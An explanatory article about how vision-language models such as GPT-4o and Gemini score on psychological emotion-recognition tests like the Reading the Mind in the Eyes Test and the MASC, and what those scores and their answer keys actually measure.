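# What vision-language model scores on human emotion recognition tests actually measure

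## What are these tests, and how does a model take one?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes text and images, and sometimes video, and answers in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini are examples. Since late 2023, when ChatGPT became able to process images, researchers have given such models tests that psychologists built to measure how well people read emotions and other mental states from faces, bodies, voices and film scenes. Models have scored above the human average on several of these tests. Some authors take the scores as a sign of social understanding, or even empathy. Others doubt that the tests measure either, and some of those doubts apply to people's scores as much as to models'.

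### Tests built for people

Much of this testing grew out of research on autism. Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. The classic tests of it are false-belief tests for children, in which the child has to understand that another person can believe something untrue. According to *Introducing MASC* (Dziobek, Fleck and colleagues, 2006), unaffected children pass the simplest version at about age three. Many autistic adults also pass but still have obvious trouble in everyday social life, so a test for adults has to be much harder.

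The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (the Eyes Test) is the best-known attempt. The test-taker sees a black-and-white photograph of the strip of face around someone's eyes and picks, from four words, the one that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The test has 36 of these items. Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) explain this format in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*. Their 1997 version had 25 photographs, each with two opposite words, such as "sympathetic" and "unsympathetic", and it was too easy. For the revision they added photographs, doubled the number of words, and picked wrong words (distractors) close in emotional tone to the right one (the target word). They also left out basic emotions such as happiness and anger, and dropped items that a test-taker could solve just by checking which way the eyes pointed.

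The test is quick and needs no equipment, which helps explain why it is widely used even though researchers still disagree about what it measures. *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026) counts more than 800 studies that have used it.

All the faces in the Eyes Test are white, and some of the words are hard. The test in Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues (2024), *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)*, instead uses 37 colour photographs of actors of several races and ages. The format is the same, but the words are simpler, such as "confused" rather than "baffled". Kim and colleagues tested 109 candidate items on more than 8,000 people and favoured the ones that correlated with a short form of the original, so the Multiracial Eyes Test probably shares some of the original's weaknesses.

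Other material shows the whole face. NimStim is a set of photographs in which people pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus a neutral expression. It has no fixed questions, so researchers build their own tests from it. *Emotional expression recognition and attribution bias among sexual and violent offenders* used 180 pictures of low, moderate and high intensity, made by blending each posed expression from ten of the people with the same person's neutral face. The unblended photographs are fairly easy, and viewers pick the intended expression about 85 percent of the time.

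The EU-Emotion Stimulus Set adds movement, with 418 video clips, between 2 and 52 seconds long, in which 19 actors express 20 emotions and mental states through the face, the whole body or a short social scene. Its developers wanted material for an online training tool for autistic children. In trials of the clips, viewers chose among six options, one of them "none of the above", and the results depended heavily on what they could see. After a correction for guessing, they recognised kindness 9 percent of the time from the face and 91 percent of the time from the body, so a test made only of faces will miss states like kindness. For a separate collection of voices, *The EU-Emotion Voice Database*, researchers recruited 18 actors in each of Britain, Sweden and Israel.

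The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) comes closest to ordinary social life. The test-taker watches a 15-minute film about four people at a dinner party, which stops repeatedly for questions about what a character feels, thinks or intends. In one scene, Cliff has been telling Sandra about his holiday in Sweden when Michael arrives and takes over the conversation. Sandra, slightly annoyed, glances at Cliff and asks Michael whether he has ever been to Sweden. The test question is why she asks this, and the correct answer is that she wants to bring Cliff back into the conversation. Answering that she wants to hear whether Michael has something interesting to say about Sweden earns no point.

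Dziobek and colleagues originally stopped the film 46 times for open answers, which a rater scored by hand. They then used people's wrong answers as the wrong options in a multiple-choice version. The version that researchers have given to a model has 45 questions with four options each. One option is right, one reads too much into the character's mind, one reads too little into it, and one involves no mental state. Only 17 of the original items are about emotions, while 18 are about intentions and 7 about thoughts, so a MASC score only partly measures emotion recognition.

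### One item, and how a model answers it

Item 32 of the Eyes Test shows a man's eyes with the words *serious*, *ashamed*, *bewildered* and *alarmed*. A person who is unsure of a word can look it up in a glossary, which defines "serious" as "solemn, grave" and gives an example about a bank manager refusing an overdraft. The person then compares the eyes with expressions they remember and chooses the best match. The target word is "serious", and the item is one of the harder ones. Half of the 122 adults from the general population chose the target word, as did 73 percent of 103 Cambridge students. Nearly a quarter of people across the two groups chose the same distractor.

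Test-takers don't have to work out what the man is serious *about*. Baron-Cohen and colleagues say the test covers only the first stage of theory of mind, naming the type of mental state (such as compassion), and leaves out the second, inferring its content (such as compassion for a mother's loss).

When a model takes the same item, software usually cuts the photograph into small patches, and a neural network turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The instructions and the four words also become tokens, each standing for a word or part of one. The model uses the whole sequence to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

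Suppose the model gives "serious" a probability of 70 percent, "alarmed" 20, "bewildered" 7 and "ashamed" 3. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of word is. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same, so the model answers "alarmed" one time in five. At 0.5, the software squares each probability, which after rescaling raises "serious" to about 91 percent and lowers "alarmed" to about 7. At 0, it always picks the most likely word.

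The rest of the procedure varies by study. Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard the original instructions, including the request to "choose and circle" a word and to work as quickly as possible. They then presented the 36 photographs one by one in a single conversation, without feedback. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, also presented the pictures one at a time, but asked "What emotion do the eyes in the image show?" Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, asked GPT-4o for the emotion or mental state that the person "is experiencing". The last two questions are, strictly speaking, different, since eyes can show something the person does not feel.

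People and models also answer in different ways. In the study by Strachan and colleagues, human participants clicked one of four buttons and could open the glossary for the Eyes Test. GPT-4o had no glossary and replied in free text, which the experimenters matched to an option by hand. When it replied that it could not tell, they recorded the answer as missing. They discarded and repeated the few runs in which every answer was missing.

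A *run* is one complete pass through a test by a model. Strachan and colleagues let GPT-4o remember the conversation within a run but not between runs, so that they could treat each run like a separate person. They used a temperature of 0.8 and made 25 runs of the Eyes Test with the photographs upright, and 200 of the Multiracial Eyes Test. Akben and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and made 50 runs per condition. In one condition, the model first saw ten solved items, which people taking the test do not get. In *The next frontier in mindreading?*, Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on the MASC by uploading the film itself, with sound. They made six runs, two each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

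Fifty runs of GPT-4o are one test-taker answering fifty times with a little randomness, so treating runs as people is a weak analogy, though convenient for the statistics. Scores vary much less across runs than across people. In Akben and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of Eyes Test scores (the typical distance from the average) was 3 percentage points across runs and 14 across people. More runs give a more precise average for that one model, but no evidence about any other model.

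### Guessing, norms and cut-offs

Someone who guesses at random on a 36-item test with four options per item will get 9 right on average. The standard deviation is √(36 × ¼ × ¾), or about 2.6, so roughly two in three guessers will score between 7 and 11.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues set 13 as the score at which luck stops being a good explanation. That threshold looks generous, because an exact calculation gives a guesser about a 9 percent chance of scoring 13 or more. The chance of scoring 15 or more is about 2 percent, so only scores of roughly 15 and up are clearly above guessing. Bard's two scores in the study by Elyoseph and colleagues, 10 and 12, are consistent with guessing. Guessing yields an average of 9.25 correct answers on the Multiracial Eyes Test and 11.25 on the 45-question MASC.

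Beating chance is easy, though. A test-taker who could rule out two of the four words on every item, by whatever means, and then guessed between the other two would average 18 on the Eyes Test.

To tell whether a score is high or low for a person, researchers compare it with the scores of a reference group, called a norm sample. For the Eyes Test, many researchers use the 122 adults from the general population in the 2001 paper, who averaged 26.2 with a standard deviation of 3.6. The same paper also reports averages of 28.0 for the Cambridge students and 30.9 for 14 people with above-average IQs. Whether a score is "above the human average" therefore depends on which group is used. A score of 30 is about one standard deviation above the general-population average and about half a standard deviation above the students' average, but slightly below the high-IQ group's average.

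Newer norm samples are much larger. Kim and colleagues published scores from volunteers who took the tests online, 17,680 for the Eyes Test and 9,295 for the Multiracial Eyes Test. Samples that large make it possible to compare a 15-year-old with other 15-year-olds. For the MASC, Refoua and colleagues compared Gemini with 1,230 undergraduates at one American university. The students averaged 33.19 out of 45, and 81 percent of them were women.

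A clinical cut-off is a score used to identify people who may have a disorder and need a closer look. The Autism Spectrum Quotient, a questionnaire on autistic traits, has a suggested cut-off of 32, and higher scores mean more traits. Of the 19 adults with Asperger syndrome (a diagnosis on the autism spectrum) whom Dziobek and colleagues tested, two scored below 32 and needed interviews to confirm their diagnosis. A lower cut-off would have flagged them, but it would also have flagged more people who do not have the condition.

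Elyoseph and colleagues treat an Eyes Test score below 22 as a sign of significant impairment and credit this cut-off to the 2001 paper, which doesn't contain one. That paper reports an average of 21.9 for 15 adults with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so some of those adults must have scored well above 22. It is also unclear what passing a cut-off would mean for a model, since there is no diagnosis to rule out.

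### Construct, validity and reliability

In testing theory, a *construct* is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Physical fitness, for example, is a construct because we can observe running times and pulse rates, but not fitness itself. The ability to recognise emotions is also a construct.

*Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. A maths exam made up of long word problems, for example, partly measures reading, because pupils who read slowly will do badly on it. To check for such influences, psychologists look at what the scores correlate with. The evidence here all comes from human test-takers. Kim and colleagues split both Eyes Tests in half and found that half of one correlated with half of the other at about 0.4 (where 1 is a perfect match), nearly as strongly as two halves of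 the same test. Both tests also correlated with a short vocabulary test, but less than they would have if all three measured the same thing. Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that people with more autistic traits tended to score lower.

*Reliability* is how free a test's scores are from random error. A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilos, then 74, then 67 within a minute is unreliable. One that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but inaccurate. A common estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to the test's items correlate more strongly, and 0.70 is a common minimum. Kim and colleagues report 0.74 for the Eyes Test and 0.71 for the Multiracial Eyes Test, which is passable. Dziobek and colleagues found 0.84 for the original MASC, though in a sample of only 39 people.

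The term "reliability" can mislead when applied to models. Elyoseph and colleagues report "high reliability" because ChatGPT-4's answers in two runs differed on only 2 of 36 items. This shows consistency within a single test-taker, which a low sampling temperature can produce even if the answers are wrong.

### Benchmarks built for software

Machine-learning researchers have their own emotion tests, which look similar but are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *MME-Emotion* (2025) is one example. The model is prompted to act as an expert in emotion recognition, think step by step, and pick the most prominent emotion in a video from a list of labels. Every model gets essentially the same prompt to keep the comparison fair. According to *MER-R1* (2026), the benchmark has eight tasks, some with laboratory recordings and some with noisy footage, and another language model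 grades both the final answer and the reasoning.

A benchmark of this type ranks models against each other and isn't meant to identify people with social difficulties. It has no norm sample, so a model can rank first without anyone knowing how an ordinary person would do on the same clips. Claims that models read emotions better than people do therefore rely on the psychological tests, which come with human scores for comparison.

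## How well have models scored?

Models' scores on the Eyes Test rose from average to clearly above average within about a year. The first published scores date from late 2023, and many of the later ones come from one model, GPT-4o.

### Late 2023: one average score and one at chance

Elyoseph and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Bard soon after ChatGPT-4 became able to process images. ChatGPT-4 got 26 and 27 of the 36 items right in its two runs, about the same as the average of 26.2 among the 122 British adults in the 2001 norm sample. Bard got 10 and 12 right, which is no better than guessing.

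Elyoseph and colleagues also report that ChatGPT-4's scores did not differ significantly from the population's, but this is weak evidence that they were similar. With a standard deviation of 3.6, a single score differs significantly only if it falls below 20 or above 33. A score of 20 would not have differed significantly, even though it is below the researchers' own cut-off of 22. The scores themselves, 26 and 27, are better evidence because they are close to the population mean of 26.2.

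ChatGPT-4 and Bard also took a written test, the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. The test-taker reads 20 short situations, such as a boss telling an employee that their work is unacceptable, and describes how each of the two people would feel. Both models scored 97 out of 100, while a French comparison group of 750 people averaged below 60. Bard still failed the Eyes Test, so skill with emotion words was not enough to pass it.

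It is unclear why Bard failed. Elyoseph and colleagues suggest that its training pictures may have come with fewer emotional descriptions. Another possible explanation is that the photographs didn't reach the model properly. The consultancy AIMultiple seems to have had this problem in an early run of its own emotion benchmark. The models it called through an intermediary service all scored between 7 and 21 percent, while those it called directly all scored between 51 and 63 percent.

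### 2024: above the human average

Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4o in August and September 2024, a few months after its release. For comparison, they recruited 53 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, instead of relying on the 2001 norms, and gave them the same pictures and question. All were native English speakers between 18 and 70 with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia. Half of the pictures were upside down, so the researchers barred phones and tablets, which are easy to turn around, and excluded two people under that rule. The remaining 51 had an average age of 34.

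The study included upside-down pictures to reveal differences in how people and GPT-4o process faces. Each person saw a mix of upright and upside-down pictures, while each GPT-4o run used only one orientation, with 25 runs per orientation. A person's upright score is therefore based on about half of the 36 items, and GPT-4o's on all of them.

Strachan and colleagues used mixed-effects logistic regression to analyse individual answers. The regression estimated the odds of a correct answer from who answered (a person or GPT-4o) and which way up the picture was, while allowing for some test-takers being better than others overall. With upright pictures, GPT-4o was significantly more accurate than the people.

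Strachan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Multiracial Eyes Test, using 400 people and 200 runs of GPT-4o per orientation. They needed the larger samples to analyze wrong answers in detail. GPT-4o again beat the human sample on upright faces. The preprint plots the average scores but doesn't state them in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. The journal version, published in August 2026, reports the same advantage for upright faces.

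ChatGPT-4o also scored significantly above the human average in a separate Eyes Test study, according to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI.

The MASC, the film about a dinner party, is different because the test-taker has to follow a story. Refoua and colleagues gave it to Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's most capable freely accessible model in September 2024. Its six scores were 39 and 37 at temperature 0, 39 and 40 at 0.5, and 36 and 40 at 1. It averaged 38.5 out of 45, compared with 33.19 for the 1,230 American students.

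The students' scores had a standard deviation of 5.79, so Gemini's average was about 0.9 standard deviations above theirs. This is good but not exceptional, since Gemini's worst run would rank above 69 percent of the students and its best above 88 percent.

Temperature made little difference. The two runs at temperature 0 should in theory have given identical scores, but the scores differed by two points, probably because large online services don't compute the probabilities exactly the same way every time.

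The MASC also includes control questions about the plot and other non-social details, and Gemini answered all of them correctly. So it did process the film, whereas it is unclear whether Bard processed the photographs. But the film has dialogue, and someone who only listened might also answer some of the questions. Refoua and colleagues point out that they can't separate how much Gemini relied on the images from how much it relied on the sound.

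Refoua and colleagues argue that university students probably do better than the general population, which would make Gemini's lead over an average adult even larger. This is plausible, but they have no MASC scores from a broader group to confirm it.

### 2025: against the best human scorers

A model with an above-average score could beat most people and still score below everyone who is good at the task. In February 2025, Akben and colleagues investigated this by running GPT-4o 100 times on each of the two Eyes Tests and comparing its scores with those from the large online samples that Kim and colleagues had published.

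GPT-4o averaged 90 percent on the Eyes Test (about 32 of 36 items), compared with 71 percent for people (about 26). On the Multiracial Eyes Test, it averaged 83 percent (about 31 of 37 items), compared with 62 percent for people (about 23).

In half of the runs behind these averages, GPT-4o first saw ten test items with their correct answers, and those items may have counted towards its score. For every run, the published analysis has as many answers as the test has items. So GPT-4o was scored on some items whose answers it had just seen, unless the researchers chose new examples for each question and excluded that question from them.

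The scores fit this suspicion. If GPT-4o had copied ten answers and done no better than usual on the rest, it would have averaged about 92 percent on the Eyes Test and 86 percent on the multiracial version. With examples, it averaged 91 and 85 percent. But a small real benefit from the examples could produce the same scores, so the averages without examples, 89 and 81 percent, are safer to use. Both are still far above the human average.

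Some of the human volunteers may also not have been trying, which would lower the human average. At least one got only 1 of the 37 multiracial items right, much worse than guessing usually produces. Scores like that pull down the mean but hardly affect the median, the score of the person in the middle. The human median was 65 percent and GPT-4o's was 82, a lead of 17 points, compared with 21 points when using the mean.

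To compare low, middle and top scorers, Akben and colleagues lined up the two sets of scores by rank. On the Multiracial Eyes Test, the results were:

- Near the bottom (the 3rd percentile), GPT-4o scored 76 percent and people 38.
- In the middle, GPT-4o scored 82 percent and people 65.
- Near the top (the 97th percentile), GPT-4o scored 90 percent and people 85.

The lead also shrinks on the Eyes Test, but the published figures for that test contradict each other. One table lists GPT-4o's lowest score in any run as 84 percent, while another lists the 3rd percentile of its runs as 77 percent.

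Comparing GPT-4o's best runs with the best human scores is also a little odd, because the model's runs differ by chance, while many of the top-scoring people really are better at the test. It makes more sense to rank an average run among people. On the multiracial version, an average run without examples scored 81 percent. The 90th percentile for volunteers was 80 percent and the 95th was 84, so the average run beat about nine in ten of them.

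The top group, which Akben and colleagues call "expert-level", consists of volunteers who scored well. They were not selected for professional skill, so the results don't directly measure how GPT-4o compares with, say, experienced psychotherapists.

The same paper concludes that GPT-4o statistically "dominates" people, meaning that it is more likely than a person to reach any given score. This is not literally true, because at least one person got a perfect score on the Eyes Test and no run of GPT-4o did. The statistical test assumes dominance unless there is strong evidence against it, and a few exceptional people in a sample of 17,680 are not enough. Groups of people also scored higher than groups of GPT-4o runs when each group voted on the answers.

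Results were less one-sided for pictures of whole faces. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* covers GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used 672 NimStim photographs of 43 actors, and each model judged each photograph once, giving 2,016 answers in total. The correct answer was the expression the actor had posed.

*Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary by the international digital mental health network eMHIC, reports that GPT-4o identified the emotion correctly 86 percent of the time, Gemini 84 percent and Claude 74 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini matched human raters overall, and Claude did worse. People usually get about 85 percent of these photographs right, so models can't beat them by much.

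Happy faces were the easiest to recognise and fearful ones the hardest. The models labelled fearful faces as surprised 36 to 52 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini did better than people at recognising surprise, but a model that overuses the label "surprised" will get nearly all the surprised faces right while mislabelling many fearful ones. Its high score on surprise therefore comes partly from the same error that lowers its score on fear.

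### The scores side by side

The table lists the results in order of testing, as far as the dates are known. All scores are for upright pictures.

| Study | Test | Model and date | Runs | Human comparison group | Human average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elyoseph and colleagues | Eyes Test | ChatGPT-4, late 2023 | 2 | 122 British adults | 26.2 of 36 (73%) | 26 and 27 (72% and 75%) |
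| Elyoseph and colleagues | Eyes Test | Bard, late 2023 | 2 | 122 British adults | 26.2 of 36 (73%) | 10 and 12 (28% and 33%) |
| Strachan and colleagues | Eyes Test | GPT-4o, Aug–Sept 2024 | 25 | 51 adults online | On a graph only | Significantly above people |
| Strachan and colleagues | Multiracial Eyes Test | GPT-4o, Aug–Sept 2024 | 200 | 400 adults online | On a graph only | Significantly above people |
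| Refoua and colleagues | MASC | Gemini 1.5 Pro, late 2024 | 6 | 1,230 US students | 33.19 of 45 (74%) | 36 to 40, average 38.5 (86%) |
| Akben and colleagues | Eyes Test | GPT-4o, Feb 2025 | 100 | 17,680 online volunteers | 71% | 90% (89% without examples) |
| Akben and colleagues | Multiracial Eyes Test | GPT-4o, Feb 2025 | 100 | 9,295 online volunteers | 62% | 83% (81% without examples) |
| *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* | NimStim photographs | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 2025 | 1 each | Human raters | About 85% | 86%, 84% and 74% |

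Percentages are hard to compare between tests because some tests are harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86 percent on the MASC and GPT-4o scored 81 percent on the Multiracial Eyes Test, but people also find the MASC easier. It is more useful to compare how far each model scored from the human average, in standard deviations. ChatGPT-4 matched the human average on the Eyes Test, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 0.9 standard deviations above it on the MASC. GPT-4o, given no examples, was about 1.3 above on the Eyes Test and 1.5 above on the multiracial version.

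GPT-4o's 32 right answers on the Eyes Test also exceed the 2001 averages of the Cambridge students (28.0) and the small high-IQ group (30.9), so the choice of comparison group hardly matters for it. The choice matters more for ChatGPT-4, which was average compared with one group and below average compared with the other two.

The rise from ChatGPT-4 to GPT-4o is large, but some of it could come from differences in how the models were tested. Elyoseph and colleagues typed the original instructions into a chat window, whereas Akben and colleagues sent a shorter question through OpenAI's programming interface.

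Among the few models covered here, only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro clearly beat the human average on a whole test. That is limited evidence for the broad claim that AI reads emotions better than people, especially since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below human raters on posed expressions that most people find easy.

### Newer models

All the models in the table are at least a generation old. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 on the Eyes Test, the Multiracial Eyes Test, the MASC or a comparable human emotion test.

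Slow publication is one likely reason that published scores cover older models. The journal version of Strachan and colleagues' paper appeared almost two years after they tested GPT-4o. *When the Body Speaks and the Tone Echoes* (Dery, Piterman and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion recognition from gestures and tone of voice, and its July 2026 abstract still covers Gemini Pro 1.5, Pro 2 and Flash 2. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* warns against applying its accuracy figures to later models.

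Psychologists have given other human tests to somewhat newer models. In *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests*, Lesigang and Pietschnig (2026) found that 430 people did better than ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3 on mental rotation and figural reasoning. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses faces, but it tests stereotypes about which faces look more competent or trustworthy, not emotion recognition.

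AIMultiple's benchmark is the closest thing to an emotion test of current models. The company showed 70 labelled face photographs to 12 models, five times each. Gemini 3.7 Flash came first with 67 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 63, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 62, and the lowest score was 51. Guessing would score about 14 percent. Across all models, accuracy on angry faces was 22 percent.

AIMultiple's photographs are different from NimStim's, so scores below GPT-4o's 86 percent on NimStim don't show that models have got worse. AIMultiple reports no human scores for its set, so the low figure for anger could mean that the models misread angry faces or that the labels are poor. With only 70 photographs, a score of 65 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, and showing the same photographs five times doesn't reduce it much. AIMultiple found no statistically reliable difference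 between any two of the models.

Another recent benchmark, EmoNet-Face-HQ, does include human judgements. Four psychology experts rated 2,500 computer-generated portraits for the intensity of 40 emotions. The benchmark's creators concluded that models, on average, did not reliably beat random guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this and attributes the result to how the benchmark collects the models' ratings. With a different method, models agree with the experts more than the experts agree with each other. That is a modest standard, because the experts agreed little on most of the 40 emotions.

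Giving the Eyes Test to a 2026 model may not be very informative. GPT-4o already gets about 32 of the 36 items right, so even a much better model could gain only about four more.

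## What makes an answer correct?

GPT-4o's score of 32 out of 36 on the Eyes Test means that its answers matched the answer key on 32 items. Nobody can check that key against what the people in the photographs were thinking. The makers of emotion tests have instead based their answer keys on votes among viewers, instructions to actors, or ratings by experts, and a match means something different in each case.

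### Votes among viewers

The Eyes Test photographs came from magazines. Schmeidel's *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading* quotes Jeremy Wilmer, one of the creators of the Multiracial Eyes Test, describing them as the eyes of white celebrities cut out of British tabloids from about 1995. The researchers who made the Eyes Test had no record of what these people felt when they were photographed, and some may have been posing.

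Baron-Cohen and colleagues therefore relied on votes. Two of them chose a target word and three distractors for each photograph, then showed the items to a panel of four men and four women. An item passed if at least five of the eight chose the target and no more than two chose the same distractor. When an item failed, the researchers changed some of its words and tried it on a new panel. They repeated this until 40 items had passed.

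A threshold of five votes out of eight is easy to meet when researchers can keep trying. If exactly half of all people would choose the target, the item would pass about a third of the time and have about a 70 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues then tested the items on a larger group, the 122 adults and 103 Cambridge students whose scores later became the norms. This time, they kept an item only if at least 50 percent chose the target and no more than 25 percent chose any one distractor. They admit that these thresholds were arbitrary, but they wanted a clear majority to choose the target and at least twice as many people to choose it as any distractor. Four items failed, which left 36. On one of the four, 32 percent chose the target and 40 percent chose the same distractor.

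The researchers dropped that item. They could instead have made the popular word the correct answer, as researchers did when they adapted the test for Chinese students. According to *Neural Univariate Activity and Multivariate Pattern in the Posterior Superior Temporal Sulcus*, an incorrect option became the new correct answer if more than half of the students chose it. The same photograph can therefore have different correct answers in different versions of the test.

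The voters also never suggested words of their own and could only choose among the four that the researchers had picked, as *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* points out in The Transmitter.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues explain that they used consensus because there is "no objective method for identifying the underlying mental state from an expression". That is a fair reason, but using consensus limits what a score can show. A match with the key means that the test-taker chose the same word as most people in a British sample from around 2000, and nobody knows whether that word is also right for the person in the photograph.

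When the answer key is based on votes, people lose points whenever they disagree with the majority, even if they are right about the person in the picture. A test-taker who could always predict the majority's choice would score 36 out of 36. GPT-4o scored above the human average, which means it chose the majority's answer more often than a typical person does.

The majority view can also shift. Higgins, Ross and colleagues gave the test to 1,181 American adults chosen to resemble the national population (*The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*, 2022). Eight of the 36 items did not meet the 2001 rules. On all eight, more than a quarter of people chose the same distractor, and on items 23 and 25 fewer than half chose the target. In the 2001 sample, 81 percent had chosen the target on item 23 and 65 percent on item 25.

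A later analysis by Higgins and other colleagues, covering nine datasets of between 558 and 9,267 people, gives the answer key more support. Young (2025) reports in *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust* that four of the datasets had at least one item on which fewer than half chose the target. In the six datasets that included votes for each distractor, between two and four items had a distractor that too many people chose. Most of the key still matches what people choose, but a few items would probably fail if researchers repeated the vote today.

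A vote is the right standard for some questions, such as how a picture makes viewers feel. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) compared models with people on this question. It used a standard set of 1,356 photographs of animals, landscapes, objects, people and faces, each rated by about 55 people. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each picture ten times, with instructions to pretend to be a person in a psychology experiment.

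GPT-4o came closest to the human averages, and its ratings correlated with them at 0.77 to 0.91, depending on the scale. The researchers wanted to predict the typical human reaction, so the average is itself the correct answer in this study. The models' responses often explicitly described their ratings as guesses about how people would react.

GPT-4o did worse on pictures that people disagreed about. For ratings of six basic emotions, the spread of human answers correlated at 0.69 with the size of GPT-4o's error. One would expect this from a model that predicts typical answers, since some pictures have no typical answer. GPT-4o also made some strange errors, such as rating one picture 6 out of 7 for sadness when people had given it an average of 1.4.

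### Instructions to actors

Kim and colleagues wanted each item in the Multiracial Eyes Test to have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what viewers think. They recruited professional actors from Boston's theatres and filmed them expressing the mental-state words from the Eyes Test. Each actor held a sheet of paper with the word on it. From each recording, they took a still of the moment when the expression seemed strongest and cropped it to the eyes and eyebrows. The word on the paper became the correct answer. The NimStim photographs also have answer keys based on what the actors were asked to express.

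When the answer key is the emotion the actor was trying to convey, the majority can be wrong. If an actor tries to look suspicious and most viewers see confusion, most viewers lose a point. A correct answer shows that the test-taker worked out the intended emotion. People use this skill all the time, but the actor doesn't need to feel the emotion and can, for example, look ashamed on request without being ashamed.

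Actors may also rely on shared ideas of what an emotion looks like, which can differ from what faces do in ordinary life. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* describes an experiment with untrained volunteers. When they copied photographs of standard expressions, the intended emotion always showed more clearly than any other. When they acted out emotional scenarios instead, this was true only of happiness and surprise. So they were physically able to make the standard faces, but for most emotions they made different ones in response to the scenarios. Professional actors might have come closer to the standard expressions, perhaps because they know what audiences expect.

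The answer key to the Multiracial Eyes Test also depends partly on viewers' judgments. When Kim and colleagues chose the final items, they checked that the actor's word agreed with the viewers' consensus, and they favoured items that correlated with the original test, whose key comes from votes. This tended to remove items on which the actor and the majority disagreed. They also changed the target for one item because a different answer fitted better with scores on the rest of the test.

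This was reasonable because an actor can fail to convey a word, and an item that nearly everyone gets "wrong" is useless for comparing people. But the resulting answer key mixes what the actors intended with what viewers saw, so a high score is evidence of agreement with both.

### Ratings by experts

A third option is to ask specialists, like the four psychology experts behind EmoNet-Face-HQ, who often disagreed.

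Expertise is most valuable when experts can find out whether they were right. A radiologist who sees a possible tumour on a scan may later get the biopsy result and learn from it. An expert who calls a face "contemplative" usually gets no such feedback. For EmoNet-Face-HQ, such feedback is impossible because the portraits are computer-generated and don't show real people whose feelings could be checked.

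Matching expert ratings shows that a model's answers agree with the judgement of a few trained people. The match means more when the experts agree, because their agreement at least suggests that they are responding to the same thing. But with only four experts, one unusual rater can change the average a lot.

Experts can describe how a face moves more reliably than they can judge what the person feels. The Facial Action Coding System, developed by the psychologist Paul Ekman and colleagues, breaks expressions into numbered muscle movements called action units. Trained coders can record that someone raised the inner eyebrows without deciding what the person felt. But the correct answers on the psychological tests in the earlier table are all emotions or other mental states, not muscle movements.

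### Why crowds of people beat crowds of runs

Answer keys based on votes help explain an odd result. Akben and colleagues found that GPT-4o beats a typical person on both Eyes Tests, but that groups of people beat groups of GPT-4o runs. Each group had 5 to 90 people or runs, and its answer to each item was the word that got the most votes.

Voting helps people so much because a group is more likely than one person to choose the most popular word. If 46 percent of people choose the most popular word for an item and 22, 18 and 14 percent choose the others, a group of five will choose the most popular word about 61 percent of the time, with ties settled at random.

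In a group of 90, the leading word gets 41.4 votes on average and the runner-up gets 19.8, a lead of 21.6. This lead varies by chance from group to group, with a standard deviation of √(90 × (0.46 + 0.22 − 0.24²)), or about 7.5 votes. The runner-up catches up only if the lead falls almost three standard deviations below its average, which happens about 0.2 percent of the time. So the leading word nearly always gets the most votes in a group of 90, even though most members choose something else.

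This calculation does not depend on the person in the photograph. A larger group makes the most popular word more certain to win the vote, whether or not that word is correct. If the most popular word is the target, voting raises accuracy from 46 percent to nearly 100. But if the photograph shows an actor who was trying to express the word that only 22 percent of people chose, one person would be right 22 percent of the time, and a group of 90 would almost never be right.

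On the Eyes Test, the popular answer is correct almost by definition, because an earlier vote determined the answer key. A new group of people taking the test is in effect repeating that vote, so its high accuracy is unsurprising. Using a statistical model, Akben and colleagues estimate that accuracy at 99.8 percent for human groups, compared with 95.9 percent for groups of GPT-4o runs.

On the Multiracial Eyes Test, the figures are 96.0 and 92.4 percent. Human groups gain less there, which makes sense because the actors' instructions also shaped the answer key. An accuracy of 96 percent means missing one or two of the 37 items. On those items, the most popular word may not be the target, or its lead may be too small for it to win every time.

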